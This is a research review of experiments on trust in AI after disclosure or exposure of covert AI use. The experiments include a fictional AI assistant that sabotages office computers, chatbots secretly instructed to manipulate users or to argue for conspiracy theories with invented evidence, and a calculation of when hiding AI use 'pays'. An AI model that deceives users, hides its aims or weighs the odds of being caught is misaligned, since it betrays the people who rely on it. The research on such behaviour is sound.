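The labels reduced the posts' credibility by 0.18 points, or about 0.22 SD, which is close to the label penalty for news. "Edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". An agency that labels its posts seems to keep its reputation but make the posts somewhat less persuasive.

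The paper's other headline figure is too high. Long and colleagues write in the abstract that people who saw an AI label retained 17% less information. They asked two factual questions about each post, eight in all, and the label lowered the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) by 17%, a change of −0.19 in log-odds. The share of questions answered correctly therefore fell by less than 17%.

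On average, participants answered 6.32 of the eight questions correctly, or 79%, which is about 3.8 right answers for each wrong one. Lowering those odds by 17% gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76% correct. The label therefore lowered scores by about 3 percentage points, or a quarter of one question. The loss is statistically significant, but a health agency would weigh it very differently from a loss of 17%.

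People who saw AI labels on the CDC's posts rated the agency as more transparent than people who read about the exposure did, but not reliably more transparent than people who had heard nothing about AI. Denying AI use had no measurable benefit over staying silent. Long and colleagues report that participants did not suspect AI in the unlabelled posts, so few of them had doubts that a denial could address.

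It's less clear why exposure did so much damage. The exposed group learned about the AI late, learned about it from the press, and read that the CDC had chosen to hide it, and any of these could have been the cause. No group read an unflattering news report about the CDC on another subject, so any bad press read a minute before rating the agency may have produced part of the 0.50 points. People also gave their ratings immediately, when annoyance would be at its highest.

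### Learning late without an accuser

Studies in which people learn about the AI late, but nobody accuses the deployer of hiding it, help separate the effect of late disclosure from the effect of concealment. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 Japanese participants to read texts such as apology letters, encyclopedia entries and passages from novels, and to rate each author. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had actually written all the texts, and the percentages were random.

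Trust in the author generally fell. It fell further as the percentage rose, and further for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for factual descriptions. Every reader learned about the AI only after reading, so the experiment can't show whether telling them earlier would have done less harm.

The readers' explanations may be more informative than the ratings. Nakano and colleagues sorted 929 of them into nine themes. The most common complaint was that the author now seemed less credible or expert (144 comments). Another 103 comments were about laziness or lack of effort, and 82 were about AI being wrong for the occasion, as in an apology. None of the nine themes is about having been misled. These readers found out late, but nobody told them the author had decided to keep the AI secret, and they complained about the AI. That suggests the accusation of concealment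 did some of the damage in the CDC experiment, but the evidence is weak because the readers were judging fictitious authors and nobody asked them directly about deception.

Researchers have used the same order to study news. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), Swiss participants judged articles before learning whether a journalist, a journalist with AI help or AI alone had produced them. As its title indicates, the study is about willingness to read such news. A reader may be willing to read an outlet without trusting it, so the study provides little evidence of how much late disclosure damages trust.

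The result was much harsher in customer service. For *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) built a working chatbot that took orders for an invented fast-food delivery service. In one experiment with 214 people, trust in the firm averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale among those who were never told it was a chatbot, 5.25 among those who read this on a separate page before the chat, and 3.82 among those who learned it from the chatbot during the chat. The last group's average was nearly a standard deviation below the others, even though no journalist or detector had caught the firm.

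On its face, this means that lateness alone can do a lot of damage, but timing may not explain all of it. The mid-chat disclosures were clumsy lines such as "I am a programmed textbot", which interrupted the order. In an earlier experiment with 160 people, the chatbot introduced itself as a chatbot in its first message, and trust still fell from 5.26 to 4.81. Putting the disclosure inside the conversation may matter as much as making it late.

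The effect of disclosure also depended on the chatbot's manner. In a third experiment, with 231 people, disclosure lowered trust from 5.35 to 4.23 when the chatbot was impersonal, but had no significant effect when it used emojis, animated pictures and the customer's name (5.03 without disclosure and 5.23 with it). De Cicco and colleagues also removed people who did not correctly report whether they had seen a disclosure, which can create differences between groups that random assignment was meant to prevent.

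Trust also varied far more after the late disclosure, with a standard deviation of 1.85 compared with about 1 in the other two groups. De Cicco and colleagues trace this to what they call speciesism, a belief that humans are superior to non-human agents such as chatbots. People who held that belief strongly lost trust when the chatbot identified itself during the chat, and people who didn't hold it lost little or none. The average drop of 1.43 points therefore combines large losses of trust with very small ones.

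By contrast, Luo and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* found in a sales-call experiment that a chatbot lost fewer sales when customers learned later that it was a chatbot than when they learned at the start. INFORMS, the study's publisher, says in its summary *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* that some customers learned this after the conversation and others only after they had bought something.

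But Luo and colleagues counted purchases, and a customer may well feel cheated after buying, which wouldn't change the count. Düppre and Roth (2023), in *The influence of chatbot disclosure on customer reuse intention*, found that revealing a chatbot after the conversation directly lowered people's intention to use it again. It also left them with a stronger sense of having dealt with a social being, which raised that intention and offset part of the loss. Late disclosure looks more attractive to a business that needs one sale than to one that needs the customer to come back.

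### When hiding pays

Long and colleagues' results quantify the trade-off in Wu and colleagues' model between a sure loss from labelling and the risk of getting caught. If an operator loses an amount of trust *c* by disclosing and *e* by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then hiding loses *p* × *e* on average. Hiding therefore loses less trust than disclosing when *p* × *e* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *c* / *e*.

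In the CDC experiment, labelling posts lowered the agency's trustworthiness by 0.01 points, while being found out lowered it by 0.51. An agency that cared only about its reputation would therefore do better to label its posts unless the chance of being found out was below about 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.51).

The 2% figure is uncertain because it depends on a loss of trust from labelling that was too small for the experiment to measure well. If the true loss were at the top of the margin of error, hiding AI use would preserve more trust than labelling it at up to a 33% chance of exposure. If labelling slightly raised trust, which the data also allow, hiding would never be the better choice for trust. Labelling could raise trust in some fields, as research on AI disclosure in advertising found effects in both directions, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026).

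An agency may also care whether people believe its posts. The labels reduced the posts' credibility by 0.18 points. If the agency valued a point of credibility as much as a point of trustworthiness, the total loss from labelling would be 0.19 points, and the threshold would rise to 37%.

| What the agency counts | Cost of labelling | Cost of exposure | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
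|---|---|---|---|
| Its own trustworthiness, best estimate | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% |
| Its own trustworthiness, highest plausible cost of labelling | 0.17 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Its own trustworthiness and the credibility of its posts | 0.19 | 0.51 | 37% |

*Calculated from Long and colleagues' estimates. The last row assumes that exposure does no further harm to the credibility of the posts, which the experiment did not measure.*

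The chance of exposure grows with time, and it's easy to underestimate. A team with a 1% chance of discovery each month has an 11% chance over a year. For an agency that cares only about its reputation, as a press office may, that is well above the threshold at which concealment becomes foolish. The threshold is much higher than 11% for an agency that also wants people to believe its posts, so a campaign manager may still be tempted to conceal.

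A seller making a single call has even more reason to hide the AI. In Luo and colleagues' study, disclosure cut the chatbot's sales by about 80%. Exposure during a call can't cut them by more than 100%, so counting only that day's sales, hiding is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below 80%. Only losses beyond the call, such as lost repeat business or a fine under a disclosure law, can lower that threshold. Employers can make hiding less attractive by raising the chance of exposure or reducing the penalty for honesty. In the University of Arizona article, Schilke and Reimann write that the threat of exposure can get people to obey a compulsory disclosure rule if employers enforce it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. But they present such a rule as only one option. According to Ober, they recommend making AI use normal and legitimate in the eyes of staff, which they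 think could reduce the loss of trust from disclosing it.

The calculation leaves out any harm to other operators, because the operator that hides its AI doesn't bear it. Suppose a scandal elsewhere made the public warier of every AI label, so that labelling lowered trust in a health agency by 0.10 points instead of 0.01. If exposure still lowered trust by 0.51 points, the agency would expect to lose less trust by hiding its AI whenever the chance of exposure was below about 20%, up from 2%. One operator's exposure would then have made hiding AI more attractive to operators that had been honest. This depends on whether exposing hidden AI also reduces trust in labelled AI.

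### Whose trust fell

We can't tell from these experiments whether the exposure of one party's covert AI use reduces trust in AI that others disclose, because they all measured how people rated or dealt with the party that used the AI. Participants rated the person or organisation whose AI use came out in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, the CDC in Long and colleagues', the author in Nakano and colleagues', and the delivery firm in De Cicco and colleagues'. De Cicco and colleagues use "spillover" to mean that distrust of the chatbot spread to the firm that deployed it, but that firm is responsible for the chatbot and so is not an uninvolved party.

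Labelled AI can escape the damage only if people treat hiding AI as separate from using it, and the CDC experiment suggests that they do. The labelled and exposed groups both believed that the agency had used AI. The labelled group trusted the agency as much as people who had heard nothing about AI, while the exposed group trusted it half a point less. If the exposed group was reacting to concealment, an operator that labels its AI has given people no reason for the same loss of trust.

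But each participant judged only one agency. No one who read about the CDC's secret use of AI was then asked to judge a hospital's labelled chatbot or another agency's labelled posts. They might have given the hospital credit for its honesty, or they might have wondered whether it was also using AI in ways it hadn't disclosed.

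## Whether one AI's misconduct counts against other AIs

People who read about one AI's misconduct think worse of AIs that had no part in it. In two experiments by Manoli and colleagues, a story about a dishonest AI assistant raised people's ratings of how likely AIs in general were to do wrong by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. A hospital with an honestly labelled chatbot therefore has some reason to worry about another organisation's scandal. But the assistant in the story sabotaged its office's computers, which is quite different from concealing the use of AI, and participants rated moral character, not trust.

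### A dishonest assistant

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that did calculations and looked up and summarised information. Some read that it was a chatbot and others that it was a person. On the day of an important deadline, the assistant either downloaded specialised software in the normal way or deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The sabotage disrupted its co-workers' work, and many were scolded for poor performance.

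Participants then rated the assistant, and either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, on how likely they were to do wrong things, such as breaking the law when someone in authority had told them not to. The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal. It also widened the groups to "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general", and everyone rated both groups.

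| Who was rated | After the routine story | After the sabotage | Change | SD effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 | 0.9 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | +2.63 | 2.4 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 | 0.7 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 | 2.4 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 | 0.8 |
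| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | +2.88 | 3.3 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 | 0.1 |

*Average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely each was to do wrong. The first four rows come from the first experiment. SD effects are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.*

Manoli and colleagues give effect sizes as the share of variation in the ratings that the story explains. In the second experiment this was 65% for Ezal and 6% for the groups, with AIs and humans taken together. In the first it was 13% for the groups and about 46% for the assistant. (The paper prints 28% for the assistant, which doesn't fit its own test result.)

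In the first experiment, the sabotage counted against other chatbots somewhat more than against other human assistants, but the difference could be due to chance. People also judged the human saboteur more severely than the chatbot. Negative judgments of chatbots in general rose 63% as much as those of the guilty chatbot, while negative judgments of human assistants in general rose only 31% as much as those of the guilty human. The first experiment may therefore show a weaker version of the clear asymmetry in the second, where Ezal's sabotage counted against AIs in general but hardly at all against humans in general.

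Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how varied humans are. They didn't test that explanation. The comparison is also a little uneven, because generalizing from one office assistant to all humans is a big step, while generalizing from one AI assistant to "AIs" may be a small one for people who mostly know AI as an assistant. The second experiment made its three changes together, so it can't show which of them kept one person's misconduct from counting against other humans.

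The term "double standard" could also mislead readers about how people rated AIs in the end. Even after the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). AIs had started with a much better reputation and lost part of it. If that reputation has declined since then, another bad story would lower it by less.

The fall probably did not happen just because the story lowered people's opinion of humans and AIs alike. Everyone in the second experiment rated both groups, and the results held when Manoli and colleagues took ratings of the other group into account.

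Trust also involves expecting good conduct, and the spillover there was smaller. In the first experiment, ratings of how likely the group was to do good things, such as saving someone at its own risk, fell by roughly 0.6 points, or about half a standard deviation, for both kinds of assistant. The second experiment's figures on this are unreliable because the overall average reported for AIs is lower than both of the averages it combines.

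### Errors in public benefits

Longoni and colleagues introduced the idea that people generalise more from AI than from humans, which they called algorithmic transference. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, all before ChatGPT's release. One used a news report about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state cut from 56 to 32 hours a week after an algorithm recalculated her needs. Half of the participants read a version that blamed a person instead. All participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong.

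Participants who had read about the algorithm expected more errors in Kentucky than the comparison group did, with averages of 5.32 and 4.84 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.36 SD). Similar experiments found differences of 0.35 SD in a sample matched to the American population and 0.34 SD among people with a background in computing or high technology. Technical training therefore doesn't seem to stop people from generalising one algorithm's errors to others. In a further experiment, participants took a 16-question test about AI and algorithms, and their scores made no difference to how much they generalised.

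Longoni and colleagues also found that people rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more alike than humans doing it (5.60 against 4.46, a difference of nearly one standard deviation). That perception statistically accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. This fits their explanation, but people's expectations of error could also have influenced their ratings of similarity.

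These experiments are limited because they compare an AI's failure with a human's failure and have no group that read about no failure. People may expect Kentucky's algorithm to make more mistakes than Kentucky's clerk whether or not they have heard about the failure in Arkansas. Some of the experiments reduced this problem by telling all participants that 35 to 40% of such calculations were inaccurate, but they still can't show whether, or how far, confidence in the second algorithm fell. Manoli and colleagues used a routine story as the comparison, so their results are better evidence of spillover.

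The same problem affects the one result that comes close to measuring trust in disclosed AI. Participants read that an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had failed at a job meant to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if that force used an algorithm, or a person, for the same job. Trust averaged 2.52 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person, a gap of 1.13 SD. Rhode Island's police had done nothing wrong, and participants knew about the algorithm. But many people would probably trust a police force less for giving that job to an algorithm even if Allegheny County's algorithm had worked. Expecting another failure accounted for 0.36 of the 1.50-point gap, about a quarter.

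In three experiments, people were also less willing to use public services after an AI failure than after a human one. Their stated willingness to apply for benefits or submit a consumer complaint was 0.5 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale. Participants were only imagining that they needed these services, and these results also lack a comparison with no failure.

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replicated this finding in four experiments in different settings. Each time, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors, whereas the earlier explanation was that people think AIs are all alike. Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different remedies. If people think AIs are all alike, an operator should explain how its system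 differs from the one that failed. If they think AIs can't learn, it should show that its system has been corrected before and improved.

### Reluctance to use other systems

Ratings of a whole category don't show what people do with a particular tool. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment in which people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The proposed reason is that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what they and AI can achieve together.

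This is some evidence that a bad AI does not make others look better by comparison, as the Barschel affair seems to have done for uninvolved German politicians. The participants still became more reluctant even though they were considering particular algorithms, which should have made a contrast effect more likely. But they had seen an algorithm do its job badly. Someone who has just learned that an operator hid its AI may instead compare systems on honesty, where a labelled one has an obvious advantage.

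Surveys show that confidence in self-driving cars also fell after real road accidents, though by very different amounts. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Truth About Cars' *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (2018) reports that 73% of American drivers then told the motoring organisation AAA they would refuse to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017. After news of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, interest in self-driving cars fell by only about three percentage points in a survey reported by Fortune (2016). Respondents still trusted Silicon Valley companies such as Tesla more than traditional carmakers to supply the technology.

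AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so the ten-point rise looks like spillover from Uber to the rest of the industry. Nobody can say how much of the rise the crash caused, because there was no comparison group and the press was also covering other accidents. The three-point fall may be just sampling error. In both cases people knew the cars were automated, and the news was about safety rather than concealment.

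*Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) lists five consumer reactions that managers should prepare for after an AI failure, including loss of trust in other AI systems.

### What limits the spread

Telling people that two AI systems have different makers can make them less likely to hold one system's errors against the other. Longoni and colleagues told some participants that states used different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the errors participants expected from the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about half a standard deviation, which was no longer reliably higher than what they expected from a human. The same message about human workers had no effect, presumably because people already knew that humans differ.

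An operator shouldn't expect as much from simply naming its supplier, since nobody has shown that a company name alone would have the same effect. The message also said that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one homogeneous group, which practically told participants how to answer. That claim would be hard to make truthfully about many chatbots, because products from different companies may run on the same underlying model.

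Human oversight also removed the difference in Longoni and colleagues' experiments. People expected fewer errors from the second state when its algorithm only made a first calculation and a person made the final decision (4.30) than when the algorithm decided alone (5.39). Their explanation is that people don't see a human and an AI working together as part of the suspect group. A simpler explanation is that people expect a human to catch the mistakes. If so, human checking would counter a reputation for error but do little to counter suspicion of dishonesty, because the checker works for the operator.

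The evidence on whether trust carries over between different tasks comes mostly from people judging a single system. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people who watched a robot perform a task changed their trust in it for similar tasks they hadn't seen. Their general trust in the robot correlated strongly with their trust in it for tasks of the same kind and difficulty (0.93 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but much less with their trust in it for tasks of another kind (0.5 to 0.6). In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, beliefs about one AI's accuracy also carried over only partly between tasks. If trust carries over less between different tasks even within one system, bad news about AI accounts on a forum may have little effect on trust in a labelled translation tool, though the one-bad-apple result shows that some effect can remain.

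Longoni and colleagues found that participants generalised more from algorithms than from humans only if their discomfort with new technology was above 3.17 on a five-point scale. The average was 3.41, so this group included people with average discomfort.

Participants in these experiments always knew that both the system that misbehaved and the others they rated, whether chatbot assistants or Kentucky's algorithm, were AI. Knowing this did not stop them from becoming suspicious of the others. None of the experiments included an unlabelled system for comparison, so the results can't show whether labelling a system as AI increases or reduces that suspicion.

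### From sabotage to concealment

How much of this applies to covert AI depends on what was hidden. The sabotage story resembles cases in which an AI's aim is hidden, because the co-workers presumably knew that the assistant was a chatbot but not that it was working against them.

Covert deployment differs from an AI's error because humans decide to hide the AI. Longoni and colleagues studied errors, but their results are relevant. When a wrong benefit calculation was blamed on an algorithm, people rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14. The rating for another brand after a brand's error was 4.21, close to the 4.46 for another person after a person's error. People mostly attributed the brand's failure to humans. If they likewise blame researchers for the secret Reddit accounts, they may lose trust in researchers but trust labelled AI nearly as much as before.

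A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a human expert who worked with AI support. When the expert made an error, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI showed no reliable change. This shows that people can blame the human without blaming the AI, although the study tested a mistake rather than a deception and, given its size, could have missed a small effect.

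It is uncertain whether people would hold a covert deployment against other AIs. De Freitas writes that people tend to blame the AI first when something goes wrong, but Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for the same harmful decision. The wording of the news may matter a good deal. "AI bots deceived forum users" and "researchers deceived forum users with AI" can describe the same event, but the first gives readers more reason to be wary of other chatbots.

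Moral judgement of AIs also differs from trust in them. A person can think AIs somewhat more capable of wrongdoing and still take their advice, much as people warned about a flattering chatbot trusted it less but were swayed just as much. Participants also knew Ezal only from a few paragraphs, whereas someone who uses a labelled assistant every day can weigh a bad story about another assistant against their own experience.

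## Trust after a chatbot's hidden aim or identity is revealed

People who talk to a manipulative chatbot and then learn what it was doing trust AI assistants in general less than they did before the conversation. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, trust fell by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on most questions. Two other experiments measured attitudes to AI among people who had used a chatbot with a hidden aim but had not yet been told about it, and neither found a decline. The revelation is therefore the most likely cause of the lost trust, but confirming this would require telling some participants about the deception and not others, which none of the three experiments did.

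### An adviser with a harmful aim

Smith and colleagues began each half-hour session by asking participants how much they agreed with four statements about AI assistants. Participants then chose a topic they were unsure about, such as overwork or paid services for meeting people, and exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot.

250 participants saw an ordinary chat window. The other 238 saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply, and participants could open the reply to see which tactic the chatbot had used and its possible aim.

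After the chat, everyone rated the chatbot and its advice. The researchers then told everyone that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate people, and explained what it had been steering them toward. At the end, participants rated the four statements again. The instructions asked them to think about AI assistants in general and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. Those products are openly AI, so these ratings come closer to measuring trust in disclosed AI than most survey questions do.

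| Statement | No warnings: before and after | SD effect | Warnings: before and after | SD effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | −0.17 | 5.22 → 4.84 | −0.30 |
| They have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | −0.04 | 4.61 → 4.18 | −0.29 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | −0.36 | 4.83 → 4.26 | −0.40 |
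| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | −0.17 | 3.47 → 3.07 | −0.23 |

*Average agreement, from 1 to 7. SD effects are calculated from the spread of all participants' answers before the chat.*

Every fall was statistically significant except the 0.06-point fall in the group without warnings. Belief in assistants' honesty fell most, which makes sense because participants had just learned that an assistant could hide its purpose from them. Both groups still agreed slightly, on average, that assistants are honest. The fall in this belief was about half as large as the shift after Manoli and colleagues' story about office sabotage, although their participants rated something different, how likely AIs were to do wrong.

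Every participant had the conversation and heard the revelation, so the revelation may not have caused all of the fall. Answering many questions about bias might also make people warier of AI, even after a good conversation. The researchers could have separated the effects of the conversation and the revelation by asking the four questions once more between the two.

### Warnings during the chat

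The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Both groups heard about the hidden aim at the end, but only one had the manipulation pointed out as it happened. If trust fell further in that group, this difference is the likely reason.

The two groups' losses of trust in other assistants did not differ reliably on three of the statements. On whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind, people who saw warnings lost 0.43 points and the others lost almost nothing. The warnings did protect people from the chatbot's influence, since those who saw them moved 3 points on a 100-point scale toward the view it was promoting, compared with 15 points for those who didn't.

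The choice of topics may explain why the rating held steady in the group without warnings, so the result is not clear evidence that people blamed one chatbot and spared the rest. In four of the eight topics, the chatbot promoted a view favourable to AI or to companies. It tried to convince people that companies generally act in users' best interests, or that AI can help with decisions, communication or mental health. Of the 238 people who saw warnings, 100 discussed one of these topics, and the share in the other group was probably similar.

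People who weren't warned were much more likely to be persuaded. Some of them may have left the chat with a more favorable view of AI companies' motives, which would have offset the effect of the revelation. Smith and colleagues don't test this, but they could by checking whether the rating held steady only among people who discussed those four topics.

### What people did with the news

The revelation's effect on trust in the chatbot itself is easier to isolate, because participants rated its advice immediately before and after the researchers revealed the hidden aim, with no conversation in between. Among people who had seen no warnings, ratings of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93 (about 0.6 SD), and their intention to act on at least some of it fell from 4.24 to 3.63 (about 0.3 SD).

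People's intention to follow the advice fell less than their belief that it was accurate. Similarly, the live warnings had reduced trust in the chatbot's motives more than willingness to follow it. After learning that the chatbot had been steering them toward something harmful, people who hadn't received warnings still rated its advice as very slightly helpful on average (4.09, where 4 is neutral). That may be reasonable, since advice given with a bad motive can contain sensible suggestions.

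People lost more trust in the manipulative chatbot than in AI assistants in general. Among those who received no warning, ratings of the accuracy of the chatbot's advice fell by 0.98 points, while ratings of the competence of AI assistants in general fell by 0.22, about a fifth as much. The two questions differ in wording and timing, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how far distrust spreads.

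The people who saw warnings could also reply to the chatbot after learning what it was doing. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 of these replies by type. About 28% disputed the substance of what the chatbot had said, fewer than 5% challenged its motives, and about 40% contained no resistance.

That last figure probably overstates how compliant people were. Participants sent about eight messages in the average conversation, roughly three of them before the first warning. They also had to send at least seven messages to complete the study, so they could not leave on learning that the adviser was manipulating them, as many customers would, and perhaps try a different one. Whether customers who leave try another AI or give up on AI advice would be good evidence of spillover.

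### Suspicion without exposure

The warnings in this experiment drew on the chatbot's hidden plan for each reply. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get such a clear account of what a chatbot is doing. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies by reading them, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Someone using a covertly persuasive product may never have more than a vague feeling that it is pushing them.

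Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how that feeling affects trust. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters, mostly in California and Florida, to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instruction about universal basic income, the subject of the main experiment. In a separate nine-day trial during that period, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue that social media benefits mental health. They assigned people to the two experiments independently, so the trial should not distort the main comparison. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the 3,160 participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's opinion of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used the chatbot without that instruction.

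The covert arguments moved people's opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. But they made the chatbot seem a little more biased and made people a little less willing to keep using it.

| Measured after eight weeks | Difference from users of the unmodified chatbot (SD) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot felt biased | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| It seemed to be trying to persuade me | +0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
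| I would recommend it to a friend | −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
| I would keep using it | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.03 |
| Trust in the chatbot | +0.03 | −0.04 to 0.09 |
| Attitudes toward AI, seven questions combined | +0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

*Published estimates, rounded. The last two rows use a larger comparison group, which includes people who went on to have one openly persuasive conversation.*

The evidence of suspicion is weak. Velez and colleagues added the questions behind the first four rows during the experiment and treat the results as exploratory. All four results are barely statistically significant when corrected for the number of questions asked.

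The null result for AI in general is more informative. Its margin of error rules out a fall in attitudes toward AI of more than about 0.01 SD, far smaller than any effect in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. Trust in the chatbot itself did not fall either, and people sent about as many messages as the comparison group. Usage is weak evidence, though, because the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

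Many participants never saw the chatbot argue its assigned side, but that alone can't explain why general attitudes toward AI did not fall. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the modified version never saw it mentioned. The hidden instruction increased the share of people who saw the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If only those people could have reacted, dividing each estimate by 0.51 gives the effect on them. The increase in perceived bias then becomes about 0.24 SD, but the largest plausible fall in attitudes toward AI is still only 0.02 SD.

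The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation that mentioned it. Smith and colleagues' chatbot pursued its aim throughout the conversation. A more forceful chatbot might have damaged trust in AI even if nobody had revealed its purpose.

### Misleading people can raise trust in AI

Another set of experiments makes that less likely. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot they knew to be an AI. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments allowed it to invent evidence. The chatbot wrote more than 800 words in a typical conversation.

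In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised trust in generative AI by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.33 SD. The chatbot that argued against the theory raised trust slightly less, by 0.37 points. A repeat with 814 people found a difference of the same size between the two groups, though it could have been due to chance.

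Costello and colleagues asked participants about trust before telling them that the chatbot had misled them. People who thought they had learned something new apparently partly credited AI. They also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more collaborative than the other one, perhaps because it supported a suspicion they already had.

The fall in trust in the experiment with the harmful adviser may therefore understate the revelation's effect. Participants rated AI assistants before the chat and again after the revelation. If the chat itself raised trust, as the conspiracy chats did, that gain would have offset part of the drop. For example, if the chat had raised belief in assistants' honesty by 0.3 SD, the revelation would have lowered it by about 0.66 SD in the group without warnings, not by the 0.36 SD in the table. The revelation's effect could also be smaller than 0.36 SD if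 the chat left a bad impression, but people without warnings rated the chatbot's intentions at 5.02 out of 7 before they learned the truth, which doesn't suggest that it did.

The three experiments used different chatbots, topics and questions, so comparing them is no substitute for random assignment. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the main one but cancelled it because the chatbot had persuaded so few people. If they had first told a random half of the participants about the hidden instruction, that survey would have shown how learning about it changes trust in AI among people who had used a real product for three months.

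### Listening to another AI afterwards

People who learn that an AI has misled them can still change their minds after talking to another AI. Costello and colleagues gave everyone who had talked to the conspiracy-promoting chatbot a notice saying that it might have used false or fabricated information, and participants confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and went through the false claims one by one.

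Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had been before either conversation. In the repeat, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the starting level. An openly labelled AI with a stated purpose could apparently still convince people who had just learned of one AI's deception.

The notice may have caused some of this drop in belief. Participants did not rate their belief between reading it and talking to the second chatbot, so the two effects can't be separated. But someone who only discards fabricated evidence should return to roughly their original opinion. Participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, which suggests either that the second chatbot's arguments had some effect or that people turned against the theory because someone had tried to trick them into believing it.

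It is also easier to accept a correction than to trust an adviser. The second chatbot argued for the generally accepted account of events, and participants had to talk to it to finish the study. Nobody received the same correction from a person, so the experiments can't show whether people discounted it because it came from an AI. The researchers did not ask about trust in AI again after the correction. The results show that an AI could still persuade people after the exposure, but not how much the exposure reduced their trust.

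### Advertising inside the answers

A commercial chatbot's hidden aim is more likely to be advertising than promoting a conspiracy theory. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested chatbots that worked personalised advertising into their replies. Most people who received the advertising noticed products and brands but did not necessarily recognise them as advertising. They still considered the chatbot more biased, more intrusive and less trustworthy when it served advertisements.

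Disclosing the advertising lowered trust in the chatbot further and made people less inclined to follow its suggestions. The chatbot disclosed this itself during the chat, so being open about an aim can reduce trust even when nobody has been caught. The result doesn't show what would have happened if someone else had exposed the advertising later. In the health agency experiment by Long and colleagues, labelling posts as AI-made barely reduced trust in the agency. That label revealed only which tool the agency had used, whereas an advertising label gives people a reason to doubt that the chatbot is acting in their interest.

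The usual way of disclosing advertising also did not work well in conversation. More people asked the chatbot to stop or remove the advertisements than clicked the disclosure link. People also asked it why it was showing advertisements, so they were seeking an explanation from the system whose purpose was in question. A false answer would be a second deception that could later be exposed.

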